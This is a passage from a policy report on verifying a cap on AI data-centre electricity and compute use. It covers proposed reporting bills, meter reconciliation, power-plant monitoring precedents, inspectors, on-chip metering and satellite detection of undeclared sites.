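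Hourly readings are of little use if operators report them only once a year. If the site starts its 100-day training run on the first of a month, and monthly reports are due ten days after the month ends, the first report would arrive around day 40, nine days before the run passed 10^26 operations. A quarterly report would arrive around day 100, just as the run finished. The monthly report wouldn't prove that anyone was training a model, but a jump in power draw would give the agency a reason to ask about it while it could still stop the run.

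The reporting threshold should be well below the size of site that worries the regulator, because a developer can spread a run across several sites. On the same assumptions, a 24 MW site could reach 10^26 operations in about 200 days, and five such sites with fast enough links could do it in about 40. Under a 25 MW threshold, operators wouldn't have to report any of the five. If the threshold were 1 MW of IT load, a developer would need more than 80 unreported sites to match the 100 MW site.

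Reporting costs are too small to be a serious objection. Voltgrid News reports that the EIA expects its proposed annual survey to take 12,200 hours of work across 1,400 respondents, or about $830 each. Even if monthly reports with hourly readings cost ten times as much, a site would spend about $8,300 a year, compared with about $53 million a year for the 100 MW site's electricity at $60 per MWh.

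### What the current bills would collect

Senator Warner's bill, S. 5054, comes closest to the table above. The *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require data centres with demand of at least 25 MW to report their monthly electricity use, annual peak demand, average PUE and the share of their electricity from each type of on-site generation. Operators of new sites would file estimates 180 days before opening. The Energy Department and the EPA could ask utilities for matching information. The bill would not require operators to report their accelerators or tenants.

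It would also give operators until 31 December to report on the previous calendar year, so the government might not learn of a breach in January 2027 until the end of 2028. Operators would report electricity "contracted for or consumed", which arguably lets a site report the amount in its contract instead of the amount on its meter. A company could be fined for carelessly failing to file but not for carelessly filing a wrong figure, because the penalty for false reports applies only to those who know that they are false or misleading.

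The U.S. Senate's *Clean Cloud Act of 2025* (S. 1475) would cover far smaller sites, down to 100 kW of installed computing equipment, or about 70 accelerators. Both the site's owner and its utility would report the site's annual electricity use, so the EPA could compare the two figures. For the example site, that comparison would cover the 60 MW from the grid but not the 40 MW from the turbines, which only the owner would report.

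The Clean Cloud Act handles colocation best, by treating a tenant that leases more than 100 kW of a building as the owner of that space, who must file separately. But the bill would also charge owners a fee on emissions from on-site generation, calculated from the electricity they report, which gives owners of gas-powered sites a reason to underreport. The bill sets no fine for failing to file, though the Clean Air Act's general penalties would probably apply, because the new duties would become part of that Act.

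Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, wrote a much weaker bill. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Public Oversight of Water and Energy Reporting Act* (2026), or POWER Act, the Energy Department would report to Congress every year on data centres that qualify for faster permits under a 2025 executive order. That order covers sites that need more than 100 MW, according to Texas Scorecard's *Rep. Roy Files Legislation To Track Data Center Water and Energy Use*. The reports would have to include water use, the cost of grid connections and the number of sites that generate all their own electricity, but not how much electricity any site uses. Operators would not have to file anything.

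Senator Richard Durbin's Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act, S. 4213, would have operators report to their state. States would pass anonymised summaries to the federal government, which would publish regional totals and five-year projections, according to PolicyRisk's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). The summaries would help with planning power lines, but the federal agency could not use them to enforce a limit on a particular site because it would not know which site was which. The bill sets a fine of $20,000 a day for negligent violations of its federal reporting rules, according to Legisletter's *S. 4213* (2026).

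| Scheme | Smallest site covered | Who receives the report | How often | Sanction for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5054 | 25 MW of demand | Energy Department and EPA, or a state that opts in | Yearly, with monthly totals | Up to $50,000 a day, or $100,000 if knowing |
| Clean Cloud Act (S. 1475) | Over 100 kW of IT equipment | EPA, working with the EIA | Yearly | None of its own |
| S. 4213 | 25 MW of peak demand | The state, with federal agencies as a fallback | Yearly | $20,000 a day for negligence |
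| H.R. 9183 | Over 50 MW | EPA | Yearly | Unspecified amount, after six months |
| POWER Act (H.R. 9019) | Over 100 MW | Congress, from the Energy Department | Yearly | None, since operators don't file |
| EIA survey (proposed) | 1 MW of IT capacity | EIA | Yearly | Depends on whether it is mandatory |
| EU database | 500 kW of IT equipment | EU database, in some countries through a national one | Yearly | Left to each member state |

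Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026), which covers bills as of mid-March, includes a California bill that would require sites of 500 kW and above to report monthly to the state's Energy Commission. Another California bill would require a developer to estimate its water use, under penalty of perjury, before applying for a business licence. A federal power report could also be made under penalty of perjury, with a named executive signing for the figures.

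### What is already law

Only one of these federal duties has become law, and it falls on utilities. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) reports that the act requires the Energy Information Administration to add computing sites to Form 861, its annual survey of utilities.

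The definition of a computing site could leave out some AI. The September draft's definition covered customers whose main purpose is to house equipment that processes, stores or transmits data, and excluded computers that are ancillary to another business, according to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026). A carmaker that trained self-driving software on a cluster inside its factory might not count.

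Data centres have no federal duty to report their electricity use. The EIA's proposed survey may create one, but its first comment period runs until 26 January 2027.

### How many companies answer

The EIA first tried to survey data centres as part of its 2018 study of commercial buildings. It picked 50 sites from CoStar, a commercial property database, for a voluntary survey. Nine responded, according to the Congressional Research Service. EIA's *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) puts the response rate at 26%, presumably because some of the 50 were ineligible. The agency concluded that it couldn't publish separate figures for data centres, partly because so few cooperated and partly because it had no complete list to sample from.

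This year's pilots were voluntary too, because the EIA ran them under a type of approval that doesn't allow compulsory questions. The agency asked for answers to the first three pilots by May and planned a second round, in at least three more states, by the end of September. Voltgrid News had found no published results by late November.

The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive makes reporting compulsory for data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment, except those used only for defence or civil protection. Each site must report its total energy use, the energy its computers use, its water use, its waste heat and a measure of its servers' combined performance. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due every May.

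The European Commission's first assessment of the database, in 2025, suggests that only about a third of the sites thought to be covered had filed, though that share is uncertain because nobody has a full count of European data centres. Some entries were incomplete or implausible, so analysts had to clean the data before calculating averages. The server performance figure would be a poor guide to AI compute even if every site reported it, because it relies on a test designed for ordinary processors.

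The European Commission can't fine a data centre that fails to report. It can only press the member states, which set their own penalties. The first reports were due a year before the general deadline for writing the directive into national law, so some operators probably faced no real penalty for not filing.

Texas did far better, with a 95% response to its grid operator's audit. The governor had paused approvals of large new projects at the time, so a developer that refused to answer was prolonging its own wait. Response rates in all these cases seem to depend less on whether the law calls a report mandatory than on what happens to a company that doesn't send one. The Texas figure may overstate how well self-reporting works, though, because many of the projects still needed something from the state, and an operator with a finished building and a signed power contract has less reason to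 cooperate.

### How accurate the answers are

Self-reported figures can be inaccurate even when the response rate is high. US factories have reported their own pollution to the Toxics Release Inventory since the late 1980s. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared those reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large drops in reported emissions did not always match the drops in measured pollution. For lead and nitric acid, two closely regulated chemicals, the reported numbers also lacked the pattern of first digits that genuine measurements usually have.

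Factories estimate many of those emissions with formulas, whereas a data centre can read its electricity use off a meter. Honest mistakes should therefore be smaller, and a good form would catch many of them before the operator submitted it. The form could reject a PUE below 1, because computers can't use more energy than the whole site. It could also reject annual use above 876,000 MWh for a site with a 100 MW peak, because that is what the site would use if it ran at its peak all year. An operator that confused kilowatts with megawatts would often fail both kinds of test.

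Deliberate understatement is harder to catch, and a cap would encourage it. European operators gained little by understating their figures, since the directive doesn't limit how much electricity they use. Under a cap, an operator that hid 10 MW would avoid buying 10 MW of allowances every year.

Outside estimates are too rough to show whether a site has understated its power by a tenth. Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* describes a Harvard-led study that located 403 of the country's largest data centres and estimated their electricity use from their power capacity. It put its Virginia sites' use at about 15% of the state's electricity sales. Dominion Energy, the state's largest seller of electricity, estimates that data centres bought 28% of what its Virginia subsidiary sold last year. The two percentages don't strictly contradict each other, because they have different bases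 and the study left out smaller sites.

### Trade secrets and security

Operators object that these reports would reveal trade secrets, and they are right about some fields. Hourly power readings could show a competitor when a company started training its next model. Accelerator inventories would show how large that model might be, and tenant lists would reveal an operator's customers. A site's total annual electricity use is less sensitive, although companies often treat it as secret too. The EU's rules keep every figure for an individual site confidential and publish only national and EU-wide totals.

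The security objection is strongest for backup power. S. 5054 would have the government publish each site's backup capacity and stored fuel, which would help a saboteur more than anyone else. A regulator needs those figures, since backup generators could supply undeclared power, but it doesn't need to publish them. Locations are harder to keep secret, as the Harvard researchers showed by finding 403 sites and measuring their buildings. To ease developers' worries, the Texas grid operator offered to publish each site's county instead of its coordinates, according to KEDT.

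Confidential filing addresses most of these concerns, provided that officials can still use the reports. The EIA's pledge of statistical confidentiality would prevent them from doing so, but they could use reports protected only by ordinary trade-secret law. Under the federal Trade Secrets Act, an official who discloses a company's secrets without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. The Act allows disclosures authorised by another law, so Congress could let the regulator share reports with inspectors, prosecutors and courts.

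Section 114 of the Clean Air Act lets a company ask the EPA to treat its records as trade secrets, but the agency may still show them to officials who carry out the Act and use them in enforcement cases. The company can't keep its emissions data from the public. A cap statute could likewise make a site's total electricity use public and protect its other records as trade secrets.

Competitors and journalists might also request the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a newspaper had requested data on how much each grocery store earned from food stamps. The Supreme Court held that the exemption covers information a business keeps private, at least when the government has promised to keep it private too. Accelerator inventories filed under such a promise should qualify.

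Publishing totals instead of individual figures protects companies only if each total covers several of them. The Clean Cloud Act would keep each site's electricity use confidential but publish the combined use of all sites with the same owner. If an owner has only one site, the published total would reveal that site's use. The bill includes an exception meant to deal with this conflict, but it refers to a subparagraph that doesn't exist.

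A delay would work better. The regulator could publish each site's monthly electricity use after a year and keep hourly readings, accelerator inventories and tenants' names confidential for longer. A competitor would learn little about the next model from a year-old monthly total. But if a site had reported 50 MW while its utility was building a substation to supply it with 150 MW, a local newspaper or a rival could notice and tell the regulator.

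## How could a reported figure be checked?

If a site buys all its electricity from a utility, a regulator can check its reported power draw to within about half a percent against the utility's own metered bills. If the site generates its own electricity from gas, the best outside record is its fuel purchases, which allow a check only to within about 10%. Checking AI compute itself would take equipment that researchers have tried on single chips but not across a whole data centre.

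These checks all rely on reconciliation, which means comparing records of the same quantity that different people keep for different reasons. To hide a false figure, an operator would also have to falsify the utility's readings and the gas supplier's invoices to match. Tax collectors have long depended on this method. The Internal Revenue Service estimated that in 2014–2016 Americans failed to report about 1% of their wages, which employers also report, but 55% of the income that nobody else reports.

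### Who keeps the records

| Record | Who controls it | Typical error | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility billing meter | Utility | About 0.5% | Wrong settings; misses on-site generation |
| Meter on on-site generators | Operator | About 0.5% if well maintained | A cable can bypass it, and nobody bills from it |
| Fuel purchases | Fuel supplier | 2% for the gas, about 10% once converted to electricity | Some fuel may go to heating or storage |
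| Server-level meters | Operator or tenants | 1% to 5% | Equipment wired around them; software that alters readings |
| Chip sales and inventories | Chip makers and resellers; operator | 25% or more once converted to power | Chips may be idle, resold or still in boxes |
| Cooling capacity | Operator, but inspectors can see it | 20% or more | Operators install spare equipment |

American utilities use a standard called ANSI C12.20, under which a class 0.2 electricity meter is accurate to within 0.2% at normal loads. A large site draws too much current to pass through a meter directly, so transformers first scale it down by a known ratio, which adds an error of up to about 0.3%. Wrong settings can cause far larger errors. If a technician installs transformers with a ratio of 3,000 to 5 and the billing system assumes 2,000 to 5, the site will seem to draw a third less than it does. At $60 per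 MWh, that error would cost the utility more than $17 million a year on a 100 MW site, so the utility has a good reason to look for it.

The meter on a site's own turbines may be the same model as a utility's, but the operator owns it and nobody loses money if it reads low. Electricity that charges a battery has already passed through one meter, so the regulator must not count it again when the battery discharges.

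Power meters closer to the chips provide more information about computing, but the regulator needs many more of them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a few standard meters may be enough for a whole data centre, while measuring each chip precisely could require redesigning the servers to fit a device between every chip and its power supply. The sensors already inside the chips are a poor substitute because they can miss short bursts of work. Yang, Adamek and Armour found in *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) that the sensor on Nvidia's A100 and H100 measures power only a quarter of the time.

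Sales records show how many chips a company has bought, but not where they are or whether they are running. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to an owner. But an owner with ten sites could still misreport the number at each site. Sales records are most useful for noticing when an owner has bought far more chips for a site than the site's declared power could run.

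Cooling provides a check that doesn't depend on paperwork, because nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves as heat. The chillers' rated capacity gives only a rough upper limit on that heat, but at a liquid-cooled site an inspector could measure it from the water's flow and temperature rise. Removing 83 MW of heat takes about 2,000 litres of water a second if the water warms by 10°C, and an ultrasonic meter clamped to a pipe can measure the flow to within a few percent.

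### A 10 MW gap

Suppose that a site with a 100 MW limit reports that it drew an average of 100 MW in June. Its utility meter shows an average of 92 MW, and its gas supplier delivered about 162 million British thermal units (Btu) an hour. A generator that burns 9,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour would produce 18 MW from that gas, so the records imply that the site drew 110 MW.

None of these figures is exact:

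- At 0.5% either way, the utility meter's 92 MW could be anything from 91.5 to 92.5 MW.
- The gas delivery could be off by 2%, and the generator's fuel use per kilowatt-hour, which engineers call its heat rate, could be off by 10% because it varies with load, weather and age. Together these put on-site generation between 16.0 and 20.4 MW.
- The total is therefore between 107.6 and 112.9 MW.

The whole range lies above 100 MW. For the total to be as low as 100 MW, the generators would have to have produced only 8 MW from all that gas, a heat rate of 20,250 Btu per kilowatt-hour, or 17% efficiency. An idling turbine might be that inefficient, but one in regular use would not. The regulator can reach this conclusion without knowing what kind of generator the site owns, because heat rates run from about 6,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour for an efficient combined-cycle plant to about 12,000 for a small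 old turbine, which would put the total between 105 and 118 MW.

The regulator should therefore treat the gap as a breach unless the operator can show within ten days where the gas or the electricity went. The gap could have an innocent explanation if the site heats a building with gas boilers, stores gas in a tank, or sells some of its electricity to a factory next door. Each of these would leave a record that the operator should be able to produce in that time, such as a reading on the factory's meter. If the operator instead points to a generator meter that shows 8 MW, an inspector should test the meter.

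The 10 MW difference between a site total of 100 MW and one of 110 MW matters because it could run about 6,000 H100-class accelerators. Server-level readings might not establish which total is correct. If the measured IT load is 83 MW, the site's PUE (total power divided by IT power) is 1.2 at 100 MW and 1.32 at 110 MW, and both are ordinary figures.

A gap of 2 MW would be harder to interpret, because it could easily be measurement error. If the regulator always ignored gaps that small, operators would learn to use an extra 2 MW. The regulator could avoid this by assuming the highest plausible generator efficiency unless the operator installs a certified meter. At 8,100 Btu per kilowatt-hour, the same gas counts as 20 MW instead of 18, which gives the operator a reason to pay for the meter.

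### What happens when sites leave the grid

The error in the example is small because the site bought most of its electricity. If fuel and meter records imply a draw of 100 MW, and 40 MW of that comes from gas turbines, the true figure could be from 95 to 106 MW. If all of it comes from turbines, the range widens to 89–113 MW. An operator could then run 10 MW over its limit every day of the year without the fuel records proving it.

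Some off-grid sites would leave no fuel records, because solar panels use no fuel and a site that burns gas from its owner's wells has no outside supplier. The regulator would then depend on the operator's generator meter, or on a meter that the regulator had sealed.

Two bills in the present Congress would push data centres in this direction to protect other customers from higher electricity costs. The U.S. Senate's *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (2026), or GRID Act (S. 3852), comes from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would require data centres with a demand of 20 MW or more to get all their energy, including backup power, from sources separate from the grid. The rule would take effect 180 days after enactment, but existing sites could stay connected for up to ten years if they were certified each year as not raising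 other customers' rates. Companies that broke the rule would pay at least $1 million a day. Davidson (2026), in *Trump AI directive could spur congressional action on data centers*, called it perhaps the leading bipartisan bill on the subject.

The GRID Act would also make companies publish each site's past and expected "utility usage". The Energy Secretary could choose to count gas utilities, but a site that bought gas directly from a pipeline company, or electricity from a power plant next door, might have little to publish. The act's daily penalty is for staying on the grid, not for misreporting. During the ten-year transition, the Energy Department would study each connected site's contribution to peak demand before granting a certificate, so the department would have its best records just before the sites disconnected.

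Representative Byron Donalds, a Florida Republican, introduced the *Protecting Ratepayers Act* (2026), H.R. 9777, in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would apply more broadly and set a shorter deadline, giving new and existing sites of 5 MW or more 180 days to leave the grid. The bill does not require metering or reporting, and it sets no penalty.

Neither bill has become law, but Google, Amazon and others are already moving in the same direction under the White House's March pledge, according to Davidson. A cap should therefore require certified meters on every generator, and the federal government already has a model for them.

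### What power plants already do

Since the mid-1990s, the EPA has required large fossil-fuel power plants to measure their own pollution continuously, under a programme that Congress created in 1990 to reduce acid rain. The law capped the industry's sulphur dioxide and gave plants tradable allowances, so a plant could save money by understating its emissions. A compute cap would likewise tempt companies to understate how much compute they used.

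A monitor must pass certification tests before a plant can rely on it. The plant checks its gas monitors every day against gas of a known concentration and, in most quarters, at three concentrations. Once or twice a year, testers take at least nine sets of measurements with separate equipment and compare them with the monitor's readings. The average difference, plus a margin for scatter, normally has to be within 10%. If the monitor reads low on average, the owner must scale up its readings from then on, but the owner may not scale them down if it reads high.

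The rules for missing data are just as one-sided. If a sulphur dioxide monitor has worked at least 95% of the time, the owner may fill a gap of up to a day with the average of the hours on either side. For a longer gap, the owner must use a figure at least as high as 90% of the readings from the previous 720 monitored hours. If the monitor has worked less than 90% of the time, the owner must use the highest reading from that period, or, below 80%, the most the plant could emit. Owners therefore have a strong reason to repair a broken monitor quickly.

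A data centre regulator could copy this almost unchanged. Suppose the meters fail for three days at a site that normally draws 100 MW but has equipment that could draw 150 MW. If the meters have a poor record, the regulator would count 10,800 MWh for those days instead of the usual 7,200. No operator would then gain by unplugging a meter during a training run.

The EPA's system would also help with the heat rate, the weakest number in the worked example. Power plants report their electrical output and the heat in their fuel every hour, so the EPA can calculate each plant's heat rate instead of assuming it. Gas-fired plants may use certified fuel meters, accurate to 2% of their full range, in place of a sulphur monitor. But the acid rain rules mainly cover plants that sell electricity, so they may not cover turbines that supply only their owner's data centre unless Congress extends them.

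Plants in the programme have held enough allowances to cover more than 99% of their emissions in nearly every year. Sulphur dioxide from power plants fell from 15.7 million tons in 1990 to less than 1 million in 2020, partly because of cheap gas and later rules. Compliance figures from the plants' own monitors would be weak evidence alone, but in 2011 scientists using a NASA satellite found that sulphur dioxide near large coal plants had fallen by nearly half since 2005, which roughly matched the monitors' readings.

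The same kind of instrument has worked less well in China, which tightened its emission limits for coal plants in 2014. The plants' monitors then showed large reductions. Karplus, Zhang and Almond, in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (2018), compared the monitors' readings with satellite data. The two broadly agreed in most places, but not in the regions with the toughest new limits, where plants had the most to gain from false readings. Good instruments are evidently not enough when the people who run them are weakly supervised.

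A company can cheat a regulator that relies on occasional tests, as Volkswagen did. American officials tested diesel cars in a laboratory, following a published routine. From 2009, Volkswagen sold cars with software that detected this routine from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions by driving the cars with portable instruments on board. Volkswagen admitted using the software to the EPA in September 2015, after putting it in about 11 million cars worldwide.

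The laboratory's instruments were accurate, but Volkswagen knew when they were switched on. A data centre operator could cheat the same way if inspectors arrived on a fixed date each year or relied on software that the operator could program to recognise a test. The strongest reason to follow the power plant model is that a meter that runs continuously gives the operator no safe time to exceed its limit.

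### Auditors and inspectors

An auditor would still have to confirm that the meters measure what they should, by tracing the cables from the site boundary to the computers, checking the transformer ratios and comparing a few months of readings with the electricity bills. This is ordinary work for an electrical engineer, and the regulator could hire private firms to do it.

Who chooses and pays the auditor matters a great deal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit whatever the true figure. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the regulator assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely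 to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories cut their pollution.

US policy on AI safety is currently closer to the old Gujarat model, in which firms hired their own auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Those auditors will examine AI safety, not electricity, but a cap regulator would be wise to assign auditors itself and bill the operators.

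Random inspections prevent an operator from preparing for a visit, but they rarely catch anyone. If inspectors drew 20 names a month from a list of 1,400 sites, any one site would have about a 5% chance of a visit during a 100-day training run. They would do better to go first to sites whose records are inconsistent, such as the one in the worked example, and to choose a smaller number at random so that no operator can rule out a visit. They would enter with the operator's consent or an administrative warrant.

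The regulator could post inspectors permanently at the largest sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant and moves them after seven years at most, so that they don't grow too close to the staff. The inspectors walk through the plant, attend meetings and can look at anything on short notice. A resident inspector at a data centre could notice a new cable or a generator running at night, and could watch deliveries.

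Resident inspectors can miss things. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, acid leaked onto the reactor lid for years and ate a hole about the size of a football, leaving less than a centimetre of steel lining to hold back the pressure. Workers found the hole only during repairs in 2002, although the plant had resident inspectors throughout. The inspectors had seen signs of the leak but did not understand what they meant, which suggests that a data centre inspector would need some expertise in AI as well as in wiring.

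The discussion draft of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would put government evaluators, a different kind of official, inside AI companies to examine how dangerous their models are. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, says the Act will include civil penalties for violations.

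These evaluators would probably work in a developer's offices and might never see the data centre, which could belong to someone else. They could still help enforce a cap. For example, an evaluator who knew that a company had begun a large training run in March could tell the power regulator, which could then ask why the company's reported power use hadn't changed. The law would have to allow evaluators to share this information.

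Inspectors could also count the chips entering and leaving the building. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose joint monitoring of every entrance chips pass through, with inspectors' cameras inside to show whether anyone adds, removes or modifies chips. They think entrance monitoring could be ready in under two years, and cite the START nuclear arms treaty as a precedent. Under that treaty, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what left it. A chip is much smaller than a missile, so guards would have to search vans and perhaps bags, but a shipment large enough to matter would contain thousands of chips.

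### Sealed meters

If the regulator owns and seals the meter, the operator can't simply change the readings. Baker and colleagues distinguish a tamper-evident box, which shows that someone has opened it, from a tamper-proof one, which keeps intruders out and is much harder to make. A tamper-evident box is probably enough for a domestic cap, because a broken seal could itself be an offence.

One proposal is to borrow two practices from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Inspectors would read the meter's log on site while the owner watches, so that no data leaves over a network. The owner could also open a random sample of the devices to check that they collect no other data. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, because even a perfect seal on one cable would not reveal power drawn from another source.

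Sealed meters for total electricity use need no new science, but meters that detect training or estimate compute are less mature. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled their chip's current ten million times a second but found that keeping only one reading in 256 made little difference, which suggests cheaper instruments would be good enough. The whole-building detector that Kimpson and colleagues designed still needs a trial at a real site.

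An operator could defeat such a meter by slipping a little training into the work that inspectors record as permitted. In Kimpson's experiment, adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold was enough to hide a run that shared the chip with ordinary inference. The EPA avoids the equivalent problem by using bottles of gas that an outside laboratory has certified. A compute regulator would need something similar, such as a standard set of recordings from chips that it controls.

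### Checking the declared work

Even a perfect power meter can't show that the operator ran the work it declared, as Kimpson and colleagues note. Baker and colleagues propose to compare how long the chips were running with how long the declared work should have taken. The simplest version of their formula is:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip per hour × utilisation)

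In the earlier example, 59,500 accelerators run for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed. They are active for about 143 million chip-hours and do 2×10^26 operations. If the inspector also assumes 40% utilisation, the declared run accounts for all 143 million chip-hours. But a cautious inspector would worry that the operator had reached 50% and used the time it saved for something else. At 50%, the same run would need only 114 million chip-hours, so an honest operator would have to explain the other 29 million, a fifth of the total.

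The inspector could narrow this gap by rerunning a sample of the declared work on trusted chips, or by checking whether the power readings match the kind of work declared. Both checks would require access to the company's code, which the company will consider one of its most valuable secrets.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to limit an inspector's access to a company's data. A tap on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world would record a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspector wouldn't see the data at first, but could later pick a hash and demand the matching data, which a secure facility would check. The company couldn't substitute a harmless file, because the file's hash wouldn't match the recorded one. The system is still only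 a design, and the team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as paying a few engineers for several months.

### Chips that report on themselves

The most direct check would be a chip that counts its own operations and signs the total with a cryptographic key that the operator can't copy. A regulator could then read FLOP straight from the hardware instead of inferring it from power use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls on-chip metering the most technically ambitious of the monitoring proposals. One design, FlexHEG, would put a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip to monitor every instruction and all data going in and out. Under another proposal, the chip would stop after a set number of operations, which would enforce a FLOP cap automatically.

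Leading AI chips already have some of the features that chip-based checks would need. They can check their software when they start and protect data from other users of the same machine. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method, but they expect that both chip-based and external checks could still be evaded until much more research is done. Nobody sells an accelerator with a tamper-proof operation counter. Even if sales began next year, the millions of chips already in use would lack one, and if chips last five years, as Smith and colleagues assume, many of these would still be running in the early 2030s.

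Chips that report their location would help an inspector confirm that the chips on a site's inventory are in roughly the right place. A chip can answer a signal from a server at a known address, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be, although it can't distinguish between two buildings on the same street. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates software versions of this as feasible in the near term, while versions with strong protection against tampering need more research.

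Most researchers who have designed a full inspection system don't rely only on checks built into the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI and found that seven included on-site inspectors but only four included on-chip checks. They also point out that when inspectors can't tell what a chip is doing, they can fall back on having it switched off and checking that it stays off, which needs no new technology.

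Checking that accelerators are idle is a much easier job for a power meter. If a cap forced the 100 MW site down to 50 MW, the operator could put the idle half of its accelerators on a separate circuit with a sealed breaker. The meter on that circuit should read zero, and any other reading would give the inspector a reason to visit.

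## How could undeclared data centres be found?

Satellite images can usually reveal a data centre that draws more than about 10 MW if nobody has tried to hide it. To find a smaller or disguised site, a regulator would need records from utilities and chip sellers, or a tip from someone who worked there. Acting on the evidence may be harder than finding it. At an xAI site in Memphis, outsiders photographed 35 gas turbines where officials had acknowledged 15. The county responded about three months later by giving the company a permit.

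Much of the research on detection is about how one government might hide a data centre from another. A US company would have more trouble hiding one, because it can't close the airspace over its building or stop its utility from answering a federal regulator's questions.

### What each kind of evidence can reveal

These figures are rough and assume a privately owned site in the United States.

| Evidence | Smallest site it would usually reveal | How soon | How a site could escape |
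|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | About 10 MW | During construction, often a year before opening | Use an existing building with little visible cooling |
| Aerial and heat images | One gas turbine, or a few MW | The day it runs | Give nobody a reason to fly over |
| Utility records | About 1 MW | At the request for a connection, or the first bill | Generate its own power |
| Air permits | One large generator | Before installation | Not apply |
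| Chip sales | About 1 MW, if sellers report every sale | At delivery | Buy resold or smuggled chips |
| Transformer and chiller sales | About 10 MW | Months or years before opening | Buy used equipment |
| Whistleblowers | Any size, but large sites more often | Unpredictable | Employ few people |

A satellite can find a large AI data centre because the computers give off so much heat that most of the cooling equipment has to stand outside. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a 10 MW site fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside a building that small looks unusual. Smaller sites are harder to identify because a 1 MW site can use the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and a 100 kW site fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

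In one test, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. The 10 MW limit is based largely on this test, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

Construction is the earliest sign of an undeclared data centre. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the usual time from concept to opening at 18 to 30 months. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of ten metres per pixel, which is enough to see land being cleared. Identifying the equipment requires commercial images at about 50 centimetres per pixel or better.

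These images can also expose false claims. In April 2025 the developer of a 100 MW site in the United Arab Emirates announced that its steel structures were complete. A picture from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seems not to have been nearly complete until August.

A company that moves into an existing building gives much less warning. xAI had its first Memphis cluster running in a former appliance factory in 122 days. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images better for following a known site than for finding a new one. Commercial images start at roughly $15 per square kilometre, so photographing the whole country once would cost around $140 million. A regulator would do better to start with places that look suspicious in other records.

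Utility records are a good place to look for undeclared data centres, because a data centre tends to draw nearly the same power day and night. Smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines do too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an EIA count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. A regulator could require utilities to list every customer with a steady load above 1 MW and then ask those customers what they do. The list would be long, but most of the customers on it would be easy to explain.

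Air permits can be just as informative, since diesel backup generators normally need one. The application gives the number and size of the generators, and sometimes includes blueprints. But local officials may not tell the regulator about a project. The AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* describes widespread non-disclosure agreements that keep the public, and sometimes local officials, out of decisions about data centres. The regulator should therefore get the permit files directly from the offices that issue them.

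### How closely outsiders can estimate capacity

The best public evidence comes from Epoch AI's database of large AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers learn of sites from news, company announcements, social media and other databases, then look for them in satellite images. They distinguish a data centre from a warehouse by its cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and substation. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they found freshly cleared land there and matched the buildings to those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

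To estimate a site's power, they count the cooling units and measure the fans, then apply two formulas:

- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- total power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from equipment other than the computers. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

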